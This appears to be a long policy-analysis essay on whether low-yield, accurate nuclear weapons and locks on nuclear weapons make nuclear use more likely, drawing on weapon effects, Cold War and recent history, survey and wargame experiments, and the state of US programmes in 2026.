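In *Nuclear Modernization, Enhanced Military Capabilities, and Strategic Stability*, Kristensen (2016) quotes a 2005 National Academy of Sciences finding that exploding a weapon a few metres underground cuts the yield needed to destroy a deep target by a factor of 15 to 25, because more of the energy goes into the ground as shock.

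Accuracy can't replace yield against a large area, or against a tunnel too deep for a small explosion's shock to reach. The United States is therefore also adding a more powerful bomb, the B61-13. Pentagon official Robert Kadlec told Congress that it was for "certain harder and large-area military targets" (*Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*, 2026).

### Burst height and fallout

If the fireball stays clear of the ground, its radioactive debris rises as very fine particles, which spread widely and lose much of their radioactivity before they come down. A fireball that touches the ground sucks up soil. Radioactive material sticks to the heavier grains, which fall downwind within hours.

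By a common rule of thumb, an explosion of *Y* kilotons causes little local fallout if it happens more than about 55 × *Y*^0.4 metres above the ground. That is about 140 metres for 10 kilotons and 600 metres for 400 kilotons. A smaller weapon also produces less radioactive material.

Lieber and Press's claim that accurate weapons can strike with almost no fallout therefore applies to explosions in the air, but not to attacks on the buried targets for which military planners most often want nuclear weapons. Kristensen calls cratering a "dirty business" and gives the example of Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, where a 10-kiloton surface explosion would spread far less fallout than a 360-kiloton one, but still some. A bomb that penetrated a few metres of earth before exploding would also spread fallout. American engineers buried even one-kiloton test devices more than 100 metres deep to keep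 the radioactivity in, and no bomb dropped from an aircraft can penetrate that far.

### Battlefield weapons and the neutron bomb

In the 1950s the US Army and its allies acquired nuclear artillery shells, short-range rockets and demolition charges. The smallest American weapon, the Davy Crockett, was a gun that from 1961 allowed a few soldiers to fire a warhead of about 0.02 kilotons a few kilometres. By the early 1970s the United States kept about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, and the Soviet Union had thousands of short-range weapons of its own.

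Officials began to talk about nuclear weapons as ordinary ones. In October 1953, President Eisenhower approved a policy paper under which they would be as available for use as other munitions. In March 1955, during a crisis over islands near Taiwan, he told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

A war fought with small nuclear weapons would still be large if armies fired hundreds of them. In June 1955 NATO air forces rehearsed a defence of Western Europe in an exercise called Carte Blanche. They simulated 335 nuclear explosions, most of them on German soil, and the press reported an estimate of 1.7 million Germans dead. These early weapons were controllable only in that their yields were low. Their aim was poor by later standards, and keeping them close to the front made it harder to control who could fire them,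 a problem that locks later addressed.

The neutron bomb was meant to limit the damage further. It releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast, so it could kill the crews of Soviet tanks while sparing more of the surrounding German towns. After the Washington Post reported on the programme in June 1977, critics in Europe and the United States objected that a weapon designed to spare buildings would be easier to use. President Carter postponed production in April 1978. President Reagan ordered production in 1981 but kept the warheads in the United States.

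The neutron bomb complicates the claim that more controllable weapons are more likely to be used. Its reputation for being usable helped keep it out of Europe, where its use would have been most likely.

### From a ban on small weapons to a guided bomb

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from overseas and removed the sea-based ones from ships. The same year, two analysts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory proposed new weapons with yields of a kiloton or less for use against smaller hostile states. Congress responded by barring research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons, in its defence act for fiscal year 1994. Supporters of the ban feared that such weapons would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war. Congress repealed the ban in 2003, after the administration of George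 W. Bush argued that it had discouraged useful research.

That administration also wanted to study a Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, an existing bomb in a hardened case that would burrow into the ground before exploding. People often discussed it with the small weapons, but both bombs under consideration had high yields. Congress refused to fund it for 2005, and the administration gave up that autumn. Physics Today's *The US doesn’t need new low-yield nuclear weapons* (2019) describes this as a pattern in which the defence establishment and the laboratories proposed new types of weapon, Congress resisted, and the plans lapsed.

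The 1994 ban restricted yield but not accuracy, although accuracy matters more in the formula. It also did not cover bombs already in the arsenal, some of which had settings as low as 0.3 kilotons. The Obama administration could therefore give the United States a much more usable low-yield weapon by adding steerable fins to an old bomb. The result, the B61-12, combined four older versions of the B61, and its lowest setting has about 2 percent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Administration officials said the work added no new military capability. Kristensen thought it clearly did, because the United States had never had a guided nuclear bomb.

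### What Schwartz and Cartwright said

Critics of the B61-12 nuclear bomb draw their best quotations from two retired generals, including Norton Schwartz, a former head of the Air Force. At a conference in Washington in January 2014, someone asked Schwartz whether the bomb's accuracy and relatively low yield would change how the military thought about using it. He answered "Without a doubt" and said the bomb would both open up new targets and work better against the old ones.

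Kristensen later asked Schwartz about the worry that less fallout would make the bomb more attractive to use. Schwartz said he expected the opposite, because adversaries would be more convinced that the United States was willing to use the bomb and therefore less likely to create a situation in which it had to.

General James Cartwright had commanded American nuclear forces and advised Obama on nuclear strategy. In a television interview in November 2015, he asked whether a president would see a weapon with a lower yield and less fallout as more usable, and answered, "It likely could be more usable" (Kristensen, *General Cartwright Confirms B61-12 Bomb “Could Be More Useable”*). Critics often cite only this answer. Two months later, he said in a New York Times article that he supported the upgrades because precise weapons allowed the country to keep fewer of them (also published in the Anchorage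 Daily News as *Smaller U.S. bombs are adding fuel to nuclear fears*, 2016). He granted that going smaller makes the weapon "more thinkable", and said that the change "makes the trigger easier to pull" but makes it less likely that anyone will need to pull it.

Both men therefore accepted the critics' first claim but rejected their conclusion. Cartwright's admission carries some weight because he favoured the programme and gained nothing by conceding the point. But both generals were predicting how a president and an enemy would behave, not describing a decision they had seen. James Miller, who had helped to plan the upgrades at the Pentagon, argued that if deterrence failed, a weapon that killed fewer civilians would be more ethical as well as more believable.

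Kristensen replied that he knew of no evidence that any adversary expected to get away with a nuclear attack because an American president would be unwilling to use large weapons. He also said that every American nuclear bomb and cruise missile already had a low-yield setting. If so, the new tail kit could have only slightly increased either the deterrent effect or the temptation to use the weapons.

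### The W76-2 and the problem of telling warheads apart

In February 2018 the first Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, called for two more low-yield weapons: the W76-2, a warhead for the Trident missiles on American submarines, and a new sea-launched cruise missile.

Engineers made the W76-2 by removing or disabling the second, far more powerful stage of an existing warhead. Los Alamos National Laboratory dates the first one to 22 February 2019. The submarine USS Tennessee probably took the first ones to sea late that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Deploys New Low-Yield Nuclear Submarine Warhead*. *United States nuclear weapons 2022* (2022) estimates that the Navy had about 25 of them, each with a yield of 8 kilotons, compared with 90 kilotons for the standard version.

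The W76-2 flies on the same missile as the standard W76, so its lower yield comes with no gain in accuracy. By the rule for hardened targets, it is about a fifth as effective as the standard W76. It is therefore poorly suited to destroying Russian missile silos in a surprise attack, and a more plausible weapon for hitting an airfield or a naval base.

The official case for the low-yield submarine warhead is that it would deter an adversary from firing a small nuclear weapon to escape defeat in a conventional war. Amato, who directed nuclear deterrence policy at the Pentagon for 12 years, writes in *Not Imaginary* (2026) that the 2018 review was meant to raise the threshold for such use. An adversary might hope that the United States would be unwilling to respond with a large weapon. American bombs in Europe could already provide a small response, but aircraft would have to get through air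 defences, and host governments might object, whereas a submarine would not need another government's permission.

Jay Tilden, a former nuclear security official whom Amato was answering, considers this gap imaginary. He thinks the United States already had enough ways to respond, and that officials make a weakness more dangerous by advertising it. According to Physics Today, many scholars doubt that Russia ever had the strategy the 2018 review attributed to it. Some of the dispute is over intelligence that outsiders cannot see. But even if Amato is right about the opponent, the threat of a small nuclear reply raises the opponent's threshold for nuclear use only by lowering the American one. That is hard to reconcile with the review's assurance, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, that flexible options do not enable "nuclear war-fighting".

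Another objection is that Russian radar operators who saw a Trident missile rising could not tell whether it carried one 8-kiloton warhead or several of up to 455 kilotons. If they assumed it carried the larger warheads, Russia might answer a limited strike with a huge one, and a president would lose the main advantage of having a small warhead.

Nobody has ever fired a W76-2, so the closest evidence of how Russia might respond to one comes from a false alarm. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it resembled a Trident missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first known time. He waited, and the rocket fell into the sea far from Russia. The incident supports the claim that operators can misread a single missile, but it also suggests that a leader who sees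 only one may wait for it to land. However, Russia's relations with the United States were calm that year, and a leader whose forces were already under attack in a war might be less patient.

The cruise missile raises a similar problem, because an opponent might not know whether it is nuclear. The 环球网 article *存在核攻击误判风险，美海军核巡航导弹项目争议不断* (2026), from China's state-run Global Times, warns that the missile would look much like a conventional one and could cause accidental escalation. The United States fired hundreds of conventional Tomahawks at Iraq in 1991 while nuclear Tomahawks were still in service, and nobody mistook them for nuclear weapons. But Iraq, unlike China and Russia, had no nuclear weapons to launch in response.

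### Crises in which leaders considered small weapons

Records and memoirs describe several crises in which American leaders could have used small nuclear weapons. In February 1953 Eisenhower suggested using them around Kaesong in Korea, where Chinese and North Korean forces had gathered. The Army's chief of staff doubted that they would achieve much against troops dug in along a 150-mile front. The armistice came in July, before Eisenhower had to decide.

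In the spring of 1954, Viet Minh forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam. A Pentagon study group concluded that three small atomic bombs would be enough to save it. Eisenhower would not intervene at all without allies, Britain refused to join, and the garrison fell.

The United States may have come closest to using low-yield nuclear weapons in 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. According to a classified history by Morton Halperin, which Daniel Ellsberg made public in 2021, American commanders planned to begin by dropping nuclear bombs of 10 to 15 kilotons on Chinese airfields. Many of them thought they could not defend the islands otherwise. Eisenhower insisted on starting with conventional weapons, and the shelling eased before that plan was tested.

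Ten years later, General William Westmoreland had his staff prepare to move nuclear weapons to South Vietnam in case his troops faced defeat at Khe Sanh. President Johnson stopped the planning. An aide who attended White House meetings recalled that Johnson feared a wider war with China. A group of scientists advising the Pentagon had already concluded that small nuclear weapons would bring little military benefit in Vietnam and might invite similar attacks on American bases.

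Before the 1991 Gulf War, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked General Colin Powell to look into nuclear options against Iraqi troops. Powell wrote in his memoirs that it would have taken a considerable number of small weapons to seriously damage even one armoured division spread out in the desert. The results unnerved him, and he had the study destroyed.

In the autumn of 2022, as Russian forces were retreating in Ukraine, senior Russian officers discussed when and how they might use a small nuclear weapon, according to American intelligence reported by The New York Times. The United States warned of "catastrophic consequences" without saying in public whether its response would be nuclear, and China spoke out against nuclear use. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, counts the fact that nuclear weapons remain unused among the successes of the Western response, though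 President Putin's reasons for not using them are unknown.

The size of the explosion was seldom these leaders' main reason for holding back. Some feared a larger war or the loss of allies. In Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, military advisers also doubted that small nuclear weapons would work well. Better accuracy would not have removed that doubt, because the targets were troops spread over a wide area. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026), a study of presidents who faced the prospect of nuclear war, concludes that none of them believed the United States could safely dominate an escalating conflict, which would have given them reason to avoid even a small nuclear attack.

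The American attack on Fordow in June 2025 is a closer test of whether accuracy makes nuclear use more likely. Fordow was a buried target, the kind the B61-12 suits best. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the B61-12 was already in service, but the United States used conventional bombs instead. Guided conventional bombs may have kept the nuclear threshold high in this case by giving the president another way to attack.

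### What non-use can and cannot show

Armies had access to thousands of small nuclear weapons for decades, but no one fired any of them in war. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the view that control increases use, which holds that leaders will use a weapon once it is small enough. If that were true, Eisenhower would have been the most likely leader to use one. He had the weapons, an official policy that permitted their use, and, until the late 1950s, opponents who could do relatively little harm to American cities.

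The number of warheads, however, is a poor measure of how close leaders came to using them. The number of crises in which someone seriously considered it is much smaller and more relevant. Suppose there were six, as described above, and that in each the leader had a one-in-five chance of using a small weapon. All six would still pass without nuclear use about 26 percent of the time. If the chance were one in two, that would happen less than 2 percent of the time. The record therefore makes it unlikely that leaders were very ready to use these weapons, but it is compatible with a one-in-five risk in each crisis, which most people would find appalling.

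The historical record also provides little evidence about weapons that are both small and accurate. The W76-2 first went to sea in late 2019 and the B61-12 entered service some years later, so nearly all the crises happened before either was deployed. The record also can't separate the effect of yield from the effects of the taboo or fear of retaliation, because no one has used nuclear weapons of any size since 1945.

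The evidence for the official claim that low-yield weapons raise an opponent's threshold for nuclear use is no stronger. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in the years before the W76-2 went to sea, when the supposed gap existed, and it has not used one since. Russia's restraint in 2022, while the W76-2 was on patrol, is what Amato's argument would predict. But Ukraine was not an American ally, and nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether a few 8-kiloton warheads affected the decision. Russia did gain some benefit from threatening to use its own small weapons. Western governments repeatedly delayed sending longer-range arms to Ukraine, partly because they feared escalation.

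### Where the weapons stand in late 2026

The W76-2 remains in service. Kadlec told Congress in April 2026 that the United States would keep it, continue to equip F-35A fighters with the B61-12, and field a small number of sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles in the early 2030s.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025), the Navy retired its nuclear Tomahawks by 2013, and the first Trump administration proposed a successor, the SLCM-N, in 2018. The Biden administration tried to cancel it in 2022, arguing that the W76-2 made it unnecessary, but Congress revived it and required the Navy to have it ready by September 2034. Supporters say submarines could stay near a possible conflict unseen, whereas bombers would have to fly from the United States or use bases that an enemy could attack.

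According to Satam's *U.S. Navy Contracts Raytheon to Advance Development of Submarine-Launched Nuclear Cruise Missile* (2026), the SLCM-N missile programme officially began in December 2025, and the Navy plans to put the missile on Virginia-class submarines and a proposed class of battleship. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Taps Raytheon to Advance SLCM-N Nuclear Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Raytheon announced an agreement to move the missile from early concepts into development.

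The missile's funding is less secure. Williams (2026) reports in ExchangeMonitor that the White House left the missile out of its budget request for fiscal year 2027 and relied on funds Congress had already provided, though officials expected to ask for more the following year. In *A Fairwell to the Nuclear Sea-Launched Cruise Missile*, Mauroni (2026) predicts that the Democratic Congress elected in November will cancel it. He doubts that China would fear a nearby submarine if it did not fear bombers that could arrive a day or two later.

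The administration wants more such weapons. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's head of policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, previewed a review that will recommend additional limited options. According to Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, Correll said that more tactical launchers would "raise the threshold" at which an adversary would consider nuclear use in a region. Colby wanted options that leaders could rationally employ, since they might refuse to order a catastrophic strike. Neither man made clear whether the United States might use the new weapons first. Liang notes that in 2022 Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese forces and arms factories in a war over Taiwan. Weapons for that purpose would lower the American threshold for nuclear use, and the argument about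 deterring an enemy's first use does not address that effect.

Russia has far more short-range nuclear weapons than NATO. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank that favours building more American ones, puts the ratio at roughly ten to one. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) counts about 100 deployed American tactical bombs. Kadlec said that China has also invested in a large stockpile of low-yield weapons for regional use. There is less public evidence for this than for Russia, although the Pentagon has named the DF-26, a missile that can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, as a likely carrier for a low-yield one. No treaty limits any of these weapons. New START covered only long-range forces and expired in February 2026.

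## What surveys and wargames show about low-yield nuclear weapons

Low-yield nuclear weapons have never been used in war, but researchers can give some participants a hypothetical arsenal that includes them and others one that doesn't, then compare how often each group uses nuclear weapons. Reddie and Goldblum did this in an online wargame and in a survey. Other researchers have varied how many people a nuclear strike would kill or how likely it would be to succeed, both of which lower yield and better accuracy are meant to improve.

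### A wargame with two arsenals

In Reddie and Goldblum's game SIGNAL, three players run imaginary countries on a map of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, while Orange has only conventional forces. Over five rounds, the players compete to build towns and bases, gather resources, and avoid losing territory. At the start of each round, they place tokens on the map and lay cards face down, which lets them threaten or bluff. They then take turns, in random order, to carry out the actions they prepared.

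In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six hexagons. In another 216 games, they also had a precise low-yield weapon that destroyed one hexagon and an electromagnetic-pulse weapon that disabled the infrastructure on one hexagon. The pulse weapon made up under 4 percent of nuclear use, so the comparison mainly tests the precise low-yield weapon. It can't separate the effects of precision and low yield, because a single card offered both.

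Low-yield weapons made almost no difference to whether anyone used a nuclear weapon in a game. The coefficients in the article imply that someone did in 152 of the 209 games without low-yield weapons and in 158 of the 216 games with them, or about 73 percent each time. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 9. The share of nuclear-armed players who were the first to use a nuclear weapon was also nearly the same, between 36 and 37 percent with either arsenal.

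Players knew which round was the last and that nobody could retaliate after it. When Reddie and Goldblum left that round out, nuclear weapons were used in 61 percent of the games without the smaller weapons and 66 percent of the games with them. This gap could also be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 14. But the results don't rule out a dangerous effect, because even a 5-point increase in the chance of nuclear war in every serious crisis would make building the weapon a very bad idea.

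Green and Purple always had the same arsenal, so the game measures the combined effect of temptation and caution. A player with a low-yield weapon might be more willing to use it, but also more wary of an opponent who has one. The two effects may have cancelled out. Nuclear use did not fall, so caution did not clearly outweigh temptation, as the deterrence view predicts it would.

A bigger problem is that the players were more willing to use nuclear weapons than real leaders have been. Nuclear war broke out in almost three quarters of the games, even when the only nuclear weapons were large ones, but in none of the real crises since 1945. Players had less reason for restraint because destroying six hexagons in a game kills nobody. They showed so little restraint with large weapons that introducing a smaller one could do little to weaken it.

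The main results also count only whether a game included nuclear use, so a single small strike counts the same as a long exchange of large ones. *Experimental Gaming* (Reddie 2019), a set of slides on the project, reports the number of attacks in 46 early games. Players carried out about 2.3 nuclear attacks per game when they had only high-yield weapons and about 4.6 when they had a wider choice that included smaller ones. The smaller weapons also significantly raised the chance of first use in those games. Reddie marked the figures as preliminary, and the effect on first use disappeared once the project had 425 games. It is unclear whether the difference in the number of attacks also disappeared.

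### The same weapons in a survey

To compare the two methods, Reddie and Goldblum also asked people to advise the leader of a fictional country through three crises: a rival's plan for a military base in a neighbouring state, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker, and finally a nuclear threat. Respondents could recommend any number of military, economic and diplomatic responses. Of the 208 people in the relevant groups, half had only high-yield nuclear weapons and the other half also had the two smaller kinds. The rival had the same arsenal as the respondent.

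The shares and ranges below follow from the published coefficients.

| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Smaller weapons added | Difference in percentage points (95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games with any nuclear use | 73% | 73% | 0 (−8 to +9) |
| Games with any nuclear use, last round left out | 61% | 66% | +5 (−4 to +14) |
| Survey respondents who recommended any nuclear use | 33% | 64% | +32 (+19 to +45) |
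| Survey respondents who recommended high-yield use | 33% | 20% | −13 (−24 to −1) |

In the survey, the smaller weapons roughly doubled the share of people who recommended a nuclear attack. Reddie and Goldblum describe respondents with the smaller weapons as about three times as likely to recommend one, but that figure compares odds, not shares.

Smaller weapons also partly replaced larger ones. The number of respondents who recommended a high-yield attack fell from 34 to 21, while the number who recommended a nuclear attack of any kind rose from 34 to 67. So for every person who gave up the large weapon, two to three people recommended a nuclear attack who would otherwise have recommended none. In the wargames, the odds of high-yield use fell by only about a tenth, which could easily be chance.

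Part of the rise in the survey may come from how Reddie and Goldblum asked the question. One group had a single nuclear option and the other had three, and choosing any of them counted as nuclear use. Even people who answered carelessly would have picked a nuclear option more often from the longer list. The share of respondents who put a nuclear attack among their top three recommendations rose from 28 to 47 percent, but the share who ranked one first rose only from 9 to 15 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Small nuclear weapons seem to have made people more willing to include a nuclear attack in their advice, but the evidence that they led more people to rank it first is weak.

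The survey may have shown a large effect and the games almost none because survey respondents face no opponent who hits back, while SIGNAL players do and must live with the damage for the rest of the game. On this reading, the survey measures the threshold for use, and the game adds the opponent's reaction. The deterrence view expects small weapons to help through that reaction. But the very high rate of nuclear use in the games, even without small weapons, explains the difference just as well, because it left little room for an increase. Reddie and Goldblum read their results as limited support for the view that smaller weapons make nuclear use more likely, and nearly all of that support comes from the survey.

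### Effectiveness, deaths and the word "nuclear"

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino found that the American public became much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were better than conventional weapons at destroying an important target. They concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear use is weak and not much like a taboo.

If Press and colleagues are right, greater accuracy should make the public more willing to support nuclear use only if it helps nuclear weapons more than conventional ones. Guided conventional bombs have narrowed the advantage of nuclear weapons against many targets. Press and colleagues also found that people who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. Using a small nuclear weapon would set the same precedent as using a large one.

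In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) found much stronger resistance. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to judge possible American strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory, in a scenario where Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea. Each person saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied the country, the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount").

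In a survey by Allison and colleagues, the type of weapon affected approval more than the death toll did. Replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one, with the same death toll and chance of success, lowered approval by 0.91 points. Raising the death toll from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered it by 0.57 points on average, and a better chance of success raised it by only 0.18. Allison and colleagues nevertheless conclude that deaths mattered most. In the survey, 71 percent of respondents rated the number of casualties as very important, and 58 percent said the type of weapon was very influential.

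When the target was Russian and the strike had a 65 percent chance of success, respondents approved less of a nuclear strike that killed "some" people than of a conventional strike that killed "a massive amount" (about 1.8 versus 2.2 in the published estimates). Cutting the death toll from the highest level to the lowest raised approval by only 0.3 points for a nuclear strike, compared with 0.7 for a conventional one. A smaller, cleaner bomb would therefore have removed only a small part of these respondents' objection, because they objected mostly to the weapon being nuclear. This is close to Schelling's argument for drawing the line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

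Respondents also accepted a greater risk of failure to avoid a nuclear strike. 76 percent chose a non-nuclear strike with a 65 percent chance of success over a nuclear strike with a 95 percent chance. Fear of retaliation does not seem to explain this aversion, because respondents expected a major counterattack slightly more often after a biological strike than after a nuclear one, yet disliked the nuclear strike more. However, respondents were not asked how bad the counterattack would be.

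The two studies' results probably differ for more than one reason. The enemy in *Atomic Aversion* was an al-Qaeda affiliate, while Russia and China can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues also offered several non-nuclear ways to hit the same target, and people may find a nuclear strike harder to justify when they can see the alternatives.

Their survey did not vary yield, which is an important limit on what it shows about low-yield weapons. Some respondents who read that a nuclear strike would kill "some" people may still have pictured a ruined city. "A massive amount" may also have meant more deaths to people reading about a nuclear weapon than to those reading about a conventional one, so the comparison may not have held deaths quite equal. Respondents might have objected less to a strike described as an 8-kiloton explosion over an isolated airfield.

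### A smaller strike beside a larger one

A smaller nuclear strike may look better to leaders simply because their list of options also includes a larger one. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, published in the Texas National Security Review in June 2026, reports a test of this idea on 2,957 American adults. The researchers adapted a scenario from *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, in which Sagan and Valentino found that most Americans put the lives of American troops first, even if that meant killing millions of Iranian civilians with nuclear weapons. In the new version, the United States is winning a ground war against Iran with heavy losses, and could end it sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city.

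At first each respondent chose between continuing the ground war and a single nuclear strike. Half read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half read that it would kill 2 million. The number of American soldiers at risk also varied. Support for the less deadly strike rose from 14 percent when the story did not mention American deaths to 50 percent when 40,000 soldiers would otherwise die. Support for the deadlier strike rose from 15 to 36 percent.

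The two strikes had nearly the same support until about 8,000 American lives were at stake. The less deadly strike gained most when many soldiers were at risk, which is the opposite of what one would expect if smaller weapons made people more willing to attack over lesser stakes.

The researchers then told all respondents that the military had found two possible targets in the city, one where a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 people and one where it would kill 2 million. Respondents chose again, this time among the two strikes and the ground war.

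| Strike the respondent saw first | Support for a nuclear strike at first | Support for either strike when both were on offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Total support for using nuclear weapons rose by about 12 points when people who had first seen the larger, deadlier strike were also offered the smaller one. Of these people, 169 moved from the ground war to the smaller strike, and only 23 moved from the larger strike to the ground war. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Total support hardly changed when people who had first seen the smaller strike were also offered the larger one. Some switched to the smaller strike, but about as many abandoned nuclear weapons, and others moved to the larger strike.

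By the second choice, both groups had the same three options, yet their support for a nuclear strike differed by about 8 points, so the list of options can't explain the whole effect. Having already considered the larger strike on its own made a difference. When different people judged each strike separately, support for the two differed by only about 4 points, compared with the 12-point rise.

Planners have often proposed low-yield weapons to people who had long been thinking about larger ones, which resembles the second group's experience. A president in a crisis might instead see every option at once, and no group in the experiment saw them all without first making another choice. The two strikes also differed in target and death toll, not in yield. An attack that kills 100,000 civilians is very different from the limited strike on a military target that supporters of low-yield weapons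 usually have in mind.

### How far players and the public stand in for leaders

Most of these experiments used ordinary Americans recruited online, not people who would decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) reports parallel survey experiments on the American public and on a group of American military officers and strategists. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons or considered them an important issue were also significantly more reluctant, which suggests that some public support comes from people who have not thought much about the subject. *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) also found a substantial gap between British citizens and members of Parliament.

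In *Would US Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Pauly examined records of Cold War wargames and found that the American officials and officers who played them were similarly reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. Their restraint is hard to reconcile with SIGNAL's rate of 73 percent, and it probably comes closer to how real leaders would behave. But the old games were not experiments with matched arsenals. Many traditional wargames also stop as soon as someone uses a nuclear weapon, so they provide little evidence about what a small strike would lead to.

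Professional experience did not make SIGNAL players more restrained. Each additional player with a national security background raised the odds of a high-yield attack by about 40 percent. That result may be due to chance, since Reddie and Goldblum tested several characteristics and most had no clear effect. Women were less likely than men to use nuclear weapons first in SIGNAL, but more likely to support a nuclear strike on Iran whenever the story specified how many American soldiers were at risk.

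Even if leaders are much more cautious than the public, small weapons could change their behaviour. Suppose a leader with only large weapons has a 1 percent chance of using nuclear weapons in some crisis. If adding small weapons multiplied the odds as it did in Reddie and Goldblum's survey, the chance would rise to about 3.6 percent. If it changed the odds as it did in the full games, the chance would stay at about 1 percent. Nobody knows which result, if either, would apply to a real leader. None of the studies of officials compared people who had low-yield weapons with people who did not.

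Support for nuclear use also varies widely between individuals, so average caution among officials offers limited reassurance when a single president can give the order. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* scored respondents on punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those with high scores were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those with the lowest. More than 40 percent of the high scorers would have killed 100,000 or even 2 million Iranian civilians to save 100 American soldiers.

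Public opinion may matter because it influences officials. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British members of Parliament and with American and British government employees. Public support made them significantly more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a country without them. It also made other countries' nuclear threats seem more believable to them. A weapon that the public finds easier to accept could therefore be easier for officials to use and more convincing as a threat.

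## Locks on nuclear weapons and how they changed deployment

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents soldiers from arming a nuclear weapon until they receive the code, but still lets them guard it, move it and load it onto an aircraft. The first PALs were combination locks and electromechanical switches. Later ones are electronic, sit inside the weapon and disable it after several wrong codes.

Locks on nuclear weapons raise a different worry from guided bombs and low-yield warheads. Leaders who trust the locks may put weapons in places that would otherwise seem too dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*, updated in 2005, warned that protecting weapons against unauthorised use might make them "more deployable or usable".

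### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons must be both ready and secure, and these requirements conflict. The political scientist Feaver (1992) calls this the always/never dilemma in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations*. Under delegative control, officers in the field have the means and authority to fire, so they can still retaliate if an enemy destroys the capital. Under assertive control, leaders keep that power. This prevents officers from starting a nuclear war on their own, but an enemy who kills the leaders may prevent any retaliation.

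A permissive action link (PAL) allows assertive control over a weapon far from the capital only if leaders keep the code. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, noted in 1962 that any level of command could hold the code. If the American officer guarding a weapon had it, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it was without a lock. Leaders could also send out the codes early in a crisis, which would remove the protection when tension was highest.

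### American bombs on allied aircraft

American nuclear weapons reached Europe years before the locks. Ferguson (2015), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, dates the first tactical weapons there to 1953 and 1954, and attributes their deployment to fear of the Soviet Union and America's wish to lead its allies. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, a collection of declassified records, the West German and Italian governments raised no objections and did not ask when or how the United States might use the weapons.

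NATO also kept fighters armed with nuclear bombs on alert, mainly to give the alliance more firepower, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Victor Alert*. A fighter could take off quickly only if it already carried its bomb. Records summarised in OpEd News' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* show that American officials therefore thought they had to mount bombs on allied aircraft as well as their own.

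American law required the United States to keep possession of these bombs, but sometimes little more than a sentry guarded them. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited a base where German fighter-bombers carried American nuclear weapons. He asked the young American soldier on guard what he would do if the German pilots ran to their aircraft without permission to take off. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. Agnew told the story years later in a Sandia National Laboratories documentary, which Burr (2014) published and reviewed.

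Agnew was travelling with members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress. At a closed hearing in 1962, the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, said that the United States had "just a token custody" of some weapons. He feared spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable allied country. He was especially worried about France, where gunmen had recently fired at President de Gaulle's car and narrowly missed him. The committee had found that officers at one base relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's supreme commander in Paris. Holifield also objected that most members of Congress believed the armed forces were following the law on possession when, in his view, they were evading it.

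### Kennedy's order

The committee sent its findings to Kennedy soon after he took office in 1961. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way. That same year, a task force led by General Earle Partridge concluded that weapons under American control were safe enough. It recommended further steps to prevent anyone from seizing those assigned to allies, as OpEd News recounts.

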